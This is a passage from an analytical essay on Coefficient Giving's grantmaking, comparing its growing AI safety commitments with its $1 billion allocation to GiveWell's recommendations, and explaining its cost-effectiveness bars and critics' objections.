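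Berger also said the funder has usually tried to set budgets by equalising marginal returns. If the last dollar spent on housing policy does less good than the last dollar spent on lead poisoning, staff should move money from housing to lead until the returns are equal. He said they do this within causes and "sometimes" across them. That qualification matters because the funder doubts that its worldviews share a common measure of good.

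Berger wrote that in some decisions, more money for one worldview still means less for another. But nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, and he wanted staff to think less about the last dollar and more about creating new organisations. Many of the funder's best grants went to groups that its own staff had helped to start, and they would never have found those grants by comparing the applications they already had.

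### The figures

AI's share of the money rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about a third in 2025. In the table, the AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's September update, and the 2025 health figure comes from Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). The 2024 total is calculated from Berger's statement that giving grew by over 50% in 2025. The $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 comes from Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026). The other figures come from Berger's reviews and letter and from Smith.

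| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total giving | About $670 million | Over $1 billion | On track for $2 billion |
| AI safety commitments | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Global health | $87 million to GiveWell's recommendations | About $150 million in public grants for health and development | $1 billion set aside for GiveWell's recommendations |

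The AI row covers technical safety, security and training for the field. The health row mixes different measures, so it doesn't show a trend. The two sides have also begun to overlap. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme on global health and wellbeing that will spend $10 million to $30 million on making sure advances in AI benefit people, especially in poorer countries.

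In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because grantmakers were short of time and helping to create a new organisation takes far more work per dollar than renewing an existing grant. By September, AI commitments were on track to almost triple. The $352 million committed in August alone roughly matched the total for 2025.

Staff managed this with larger grants and quicker decisions. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million that the funder has ever made date from 2026. The largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute 12 days after first speaking to the funder. Quick approval saves staff time but gives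 less protection against the inflated estimates Berger had warned about.

These figures are commitments, which can be much larger than the amount paid so far. Redwood Research's latest funding of more than $70 million covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three.

The difference may also explain why the 2026 figures don't add up. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) attributes roughly half of the $2 billion total to the GiveWell allocation. AI commitments of over $1 billion would then leave nothing for pandemics, farm animals, science or housing, so the total and the AI figure probably count money in different ways. The health money had not all gone out either. By 30 November, according to Reid, the funder had made about $373 million in grants that year on GiveWell's recommendation. Funding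 for both AI and global health plainly grew fast in 2026, but these figures aren't enough to work out the precise split.

### Who decides

Berger doesn't control most of this money, because Tuna and Moskovitz can decline the grants the organisation recommends. In the review of 2023, Berger wrote that the couple had become more involved and that some decisions staff once made alone would now reflect their views.

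In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from some areas and declined to enter others, including some in AI. In forum comments, Berger said that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy, had weighed the costs and benefits and made the decision. He said he and his staff would face "somewhat more constraints". Good Ventures was later willing again to consider work on digital minds, which includes the question of whether AI systems matter morally. It also agreed to consider more proposals on right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, case by case.

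Other donors have their own preferences. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who chooses AI safety and farm animal grants one at a time. In the review of 2024, Berger argued that donors' money is not interchangeable, so the spread of grants across causes no longer shows what the organisation's leaders would recommend if they were free to choose.

That is a good reason not to read the totals as a statement of Berger's views, but it explains only part of the split, because other donors supplied about a fifth of the money in 2025 and most of the rest came from Good Ventures. If another donor pays for an AI grant that Good Ventures would have made, Good Ventures can also spend the same amount on something else. Berger acknowledged this risk and said the organisation had no clear principles for handling it beyond being open with donors.

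### Critics who want more for AI

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety in 2024, but Berger, looking back, wrote that it should have expanded earlier and was "now playing catchup". It had struggled to hire senior staff, earlier technical grants had disappointed, and staff had been slow to see that better models were changing what the research could achieve. This complicates the argument from feedback that Berger made in 2021, because the funder did learn from disappointing results, but those results came from weaker models and were a poor guide to research on stronger ones.

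Hiring had been a problem for years. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff working on them only doubled. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on its impact in this area.

Other critics think the funder gives too much to causes besides AI. On the EA Forum, Eric Dalva called the larger GiveWell commitment a bad decision under a wide range of views about AI and biosecurity. Dalva became much less opposed after hearing that the money might not come at the expense of those causes. If staff time limits AI grants, a dollar for malaria nets needn't displace a dollar for AI this year. It could still displace one later, because the funder could instead save the money until it had enough staff to spend it well.

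### Critics who want less for AI

Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin that effective altruism has drifted from helping distant strangers to supporting its own members. Of roughly $840 million in Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, Davis counted nearly $490 million for long-term risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development. The gap depends heavily on what one counts. Michael Townsend's 2025 figure for all of global health and wellbeing was $400 million, about the same as the $416 million committed to AI and biosecurity.

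Coefficient Giving looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and Davis also argued that AI safety falls short on the last two. He said nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe. Berger's evidence doesn't refute this, because research can produce useful tests without producing a plan. Davis also questioned whether the field is neglected, since Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. But that valuation reflects what investors hope to earn from AI, not money for independent checks on it. Berger told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", referring to AI companies, and that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

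Davis also objects that much safety research makes AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, has improved their performance without solving alignment. Nielsen had raised a similar worry with Berger before 2021. Faster progress makes the worry more serious, because research that speeds up AI does more harm when there is already little time to prepare.

The charge of insularity has some basis. Coefficient Giving funds many of the employers in the field MATS trains people for, and Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had joined the MATS staff. These ties make outside scrutiny more valuable, though they don't show that the grants are bad.

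Some people also accused Open Philanthropy of having too much influence over AI policy. Berger replied that its grantees disagree with one another. It had funded the groups behind one paper that found language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and another that found current models didn't raise the risk of a biological attack. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, similarly writes that many people in the wider movement, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. Such disagreement makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy is promoting a single answer, but the funder still has a large say in which questions people study.

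The money for checking AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies. TNW warned that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for independent scrutiny just when the case for it grew stronger. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's fortune is heavily exposed to AI. However, one commenter on those questions suggested that safety funding would matter less if AI slowed down. Coefficient Giving has dealt with a narrower conflict of interest. It will give any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a stake in the companies Coefficient Giving funds this way, but the policy doesn't cover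 its donors' other investments.

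## The $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised the amount it had set aside that year for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, while its AI commitments were on track to almost triple. The increase nearly doubled what it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Most of its stated reasons were about when to spend its health money, and fast AI progress is a reason to spend it soon.

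### Why spend faster on health

Coefficient Giving increased its allocation mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other donors to give much more to global health in later years, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Donors who fund the most cost-effective work first will save more lives if they spread their money evenly over time. If they give little this year and a lot next year, they leave cheap ways of saving lives unfunded now and pay for more expensive ones later. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use much larger sums.

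Coefficient Giving didn't name the source of the expected money, but said much of it depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". Shares in AI companies are the most likely source. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

AI progress was a secondary reason. If transformative AI arrives safely, it could make the world so much richer that far fewer people need health charity. Money saved for the 2040s might then do little good, whereas a malaria net bought in 2026 protects a child now. Expecting transformative AI sooner is therefore a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner, but it doesn't determine how big that budget should be. Someone who accepts the argument could still want the money moved to AI.

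The stated reasons for the $1 billion did not include cuts in government aid. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell said that about $50 million of the more than $400 million committed so far that year was for grants that directly addressed the cuts. In September, Coefficient Giving (2026) launched a separate $165 million fund to help poorer countries adjust after total aid fell by more than 20% in 2025. The cuts probably leave more good programmes for GiveWell to fund, so they may have influenced the $1 billion commitment indirectly.

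Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures made the decision together. Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and staff said they deferred more to that wish because they expected more money later. In November, that wish became the main reason for a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. Reid attributed this new commitment primarily to Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving had called July's increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", but its commitments for 2026 to 2028 now total $4.5 billion.

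### The hundredfold advantage of helping the poorest

Sending so much of the money through GiveWell needs a justification beyond wanting to spend faster on health. Berger had laid out much of that justification in 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*.

Berger argued that money for the world's poorest people starts with a large multiplier, just as a policy campaign or scientific discovery can produce benefits worth many times its cost. He assumed that doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, however rich or poor they are. Doubling an average American's income for a year would take about $34,000. After setting aside 10% for costs, the same sum would double the incomes of about 106 people who live on $290 a year, the average among recipients of GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. A dollar therefore does roughly 100 times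 as much good for them as for an average American.

A $1 million campaign that saves the US government $100 million does only as much good as giving the $1 million to GiveDirectly. GiveWell had also found charities that still needed money and that it thought did five to 15 times as much good as cash. To compete with those, the campaign would have to save between $500 million and $1.5 billion.

Few of Open Philanthropy's own grants looked that good. Berger examined 33 of the larger grants for science and US policy, worth $73 million in total, for which staff had made rough estimates. All 33 passed the cash standard, but only eight reached 1,000 times their cost. One grant to the research project Target Malaria made up more than half the money in those eight. Berger thought even these estimates were probably inflated.

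He also gave reasons to keep funding the work. One or two great successes could make up for all the failures, and the 33 estimates averaged slightly more than 1,000 when weighted by dollars. People who think we owe more to our fellow citizens would rate the American grants higher. Berger still expected that some research and advocacy could outperform GiveWell's charities, most plausibly if it was aimed at the global poor and so benefited from both multipliers.

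### What "2,100x" means

The funder turned this reasoning into a bar, the minimum good per dollar that it expects of a grant. In a technical post of November 2021, Open Philanthropy defined 1x as the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Giving $1 to someone who earns $500 is then worth 100x. The post values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so for health grants

multiple = $100,000 / (cost of saving one year of healthy life)

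A grant must save a healthy year of life for about $48 to meet a bar of 2,100x, or for $100 to meet a bar of 1,000x. These figures depend on valuing a healthy year at $100,000, which is a judgement. Open Philanthropy had previously used $50,000, and doubled it partly because surveyed families in rural Kenya and Ghana valued an extra year of life at between 2.1 and 3.8 years of income.

Berger applied the bar to science in a forum comment, when it stood at about 2,100x. Staff valued ordinary research funding at 70x, far too low to pass:

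2,100 / 70 = 30

A $1 million grant for science policy therefore has to do as much good as $30 million of ordinary research funding, perhaps by changing how a government spends its research budget. Berger agreed that this was a demanding requirement and that people could reasonably doubt whether grants meet it, but he thought some did. The 30-fold requirement assumes that ordinary research funding is worth 70x. A colleague's estimates ran from 50x, which would require 42-fold leverage, to 330x, which would require about sixfold. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its bar to about 1,000x, so a grant now needs about 14-fold leverage if research is worth 70x.

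This bar ranks health, science and policy grants against one another, but not against AI grants. The technical post covers benefits to people within global health and wellbeing, and leaves farm animals and the far future to worldview diversification. A bed net grant that scores 1,500x ranks above a science grant that scores 900x, but these scores don't show whether it is better than a grant for AI safety.

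The comparison is rough even among health grants. In 2025, researchers at both organisations rated a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Coefficient Giving's staff rated them about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's staff did. Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that this, together with a new estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health, made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better than before.

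### Why GiveWell's money rises and falls so sharply

In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) explained why a small change in the bar can move a lot of money to or from GiveWell. Suppose the first $10 million for a bed net charity scores 1,100x. The next $10 million might score 1,000x, because the charity can buy similar nets for a slightly less malarial region. The first $10 million for malaria research might score 2,000x and the next only 500x, because few suitable researchers are left to hire. Raising the bar from 950x to 1,050x would cut the second net grant but leave research funding unchanged.

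| Date of decision | Allocation to GiveWell's recommendations | Health bar |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | $64 million | 100x |
| November 2021 | $300 million, with plans for $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023 | About 1,000x |
| July 2022 | $350 million | 1,100x to 1,200x |
| October 2023 | $300 million over three years | Just over 2,000x |
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | About 2,000x |
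| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026 | About 1,000x |

Karnofsky (2018), in *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, derived the 2018 figure from the 10% of capital reserved for "straightforward charity", not from the bar. By 2021 the funder's assets had grown and GiveWell was finding many more good programmes, so Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, announced $300 million, three times the previous year's amount, and planned to give still more. When the assets shrank in 2022, Berger and Favaloro cut that year's plan from $500 million to $350 million, although GiveWell had found more to fund than either organisation expected. Berger was less cautious in his own giving. He and his wife had saved a fund for an exceptional opportunity, and he planned to recommend half of it to GiveWell's charities that year.

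By July 2026, Coefficient Giving's own figures strongly supported giving GiveWell more money. Coefficient Giving estimated that its new bar of 1,000x equalled about 4.5 times the value of cash transfers in GiveWell's units. GiveWell had lowered its own threshold that year from eight times to six, which converts to about 1,300x. A programme that just met GiveWell's threshold would therefore do about a third more good per dollar than a health grant Coefficient Giving made itself that just met its own bar. GiveWell could also distribute a very large sum without taking up much of Coefficient Giving's staff time.

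Another of Berger's reasons was diversification, since GiveWell's grants mostly pay for services with good evidence behind them, whereas Coefficient Giving's own health grants are riskier bets on policy and research. He considered a mix of the two "a modestly valuable additional form of worldview diversification". Reid did not share this reason, thinking that the comparison of bars already captured these benefits. Berger was applying the same caution to choices within global health that he applies to the choice between health and AI.

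### AI safety and animals as rivals for the money

The argument about timing doesn't address the objection of people such as Eric Dalva, who would rather protect the money for AI and biosecurity. The shortage of AI grantmaking staff addresses it only while the shortage lasts, and worldview diversification does so only if they accept that principle.

Bed nets can still be a good purchase for someone who worries about AI. Suppose a child saved from malaria would live another 60 years, but there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. The expected gain falls from 60 years to 55. Someone who believes this can value nets almost as highly as before, so the case against buying them has to be that AI grants would do far more good. Berger doesn't trust anyone to make that comparison precisely.

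Ariel Simnegar's argument that hen campaigns do far more good per dollar than GiveWell's charities also still holds, because the bar leaves animals out. But an extra $825 million in one year would use up the remaining opportunities in farm animal welfare much faster than in malaria control. Open Philanthropy noted in October 2023 that farm animal welfare had few other donors, so its own money was already paying for some of the best work. This is a good reason not to spend the whole increase on animals, though it doesn't rule out spending a larger part of it on them.

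### Dependence on one evaluator

GiveWell expected its grants in 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion, so a single donor could supply most of the money. GiveWell alone would decide where it went, so a mistake in its methods would affect a large part of the field. GiveWell also had to grow very fast. GiveWell (2026) reported raising $616 million and directing $427 million in its 2025 accounting year. Its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, and it was looking for larger grants to make than before, which may favour big charities over small new ones.

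Other evaluators might also measure different things. Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework*, pointed out that the funder's framework in practice weighs only two outcomes, higher incomes and added years of life. A treatment for depression might relieve a great deal of misery but add little to either. Plant's criticism has merit because most of the health benefit in the framework comes from preventing deaths. The framework's unit of health also allows for years spent in poor health, though, and Open Philanthropy consulted surveys of life satisfaction when it set the value of a healthy year.

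Coefficient Giving has since put money into other approaches. In September 2026 it invited proposals for new health funds, each led by one person responsible for solving a particular problem, and offered established proposals $10 million to $50 million or more. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it said it wanted the field to become "less dependent on any single funder, including us". *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund* (Kennedy and Klemin, 2026) described another $135 million for testing new uses of cheap medicines. These funds bring in more methods and people, but Coefficient Giving still chooses which ones to start, so they will reduce its influence only if other donors join.

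### Have effective altruist funders abandoned the poor?

Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin that effective altruism has drifted away from helping distant strangers, and the allocations of 2023 to 2025 fit that criticism fairly well. GiveWell's recommendations received $350 million in 2022 and then $100 million a year, a fifth of what Berger had planned for 2023. GiveWell did not expect any support after 2025.

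The shift towards catastrophic risks was only part of the explanation. The funder also had less money, and its new health programmes, such as work on air pollution in South Asia, competed with GiveWell for what remained. The funder expected total spending on global health and wellbeing to stay near its 2021 level.

The charge does not fit 2026. The $1 billion was about as much as Coefficient Giving was on track to commit to AI safety that year. Its largest grant ever went to bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for which it provided $212 million and GiveWell another $64 million. Much of the $1 billion had not reached charities by the end of November, but that is a delay in spending rather than a reduction in support for the poor.

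Davis could more fairly object that help for the poor now depends on how well the AI industry does. Coefficient Giving is paying charities to expand before the donors expected to sustain them have given the money. It acknowledged in July that this money might never arrive, and in September it judged that future funding was as likely to be low or zero as to be much larger than it expected. If AI shares collapse, the nets bought in 2026 will still have saved lives, but the charities that grew to distribute them may have to shrink.
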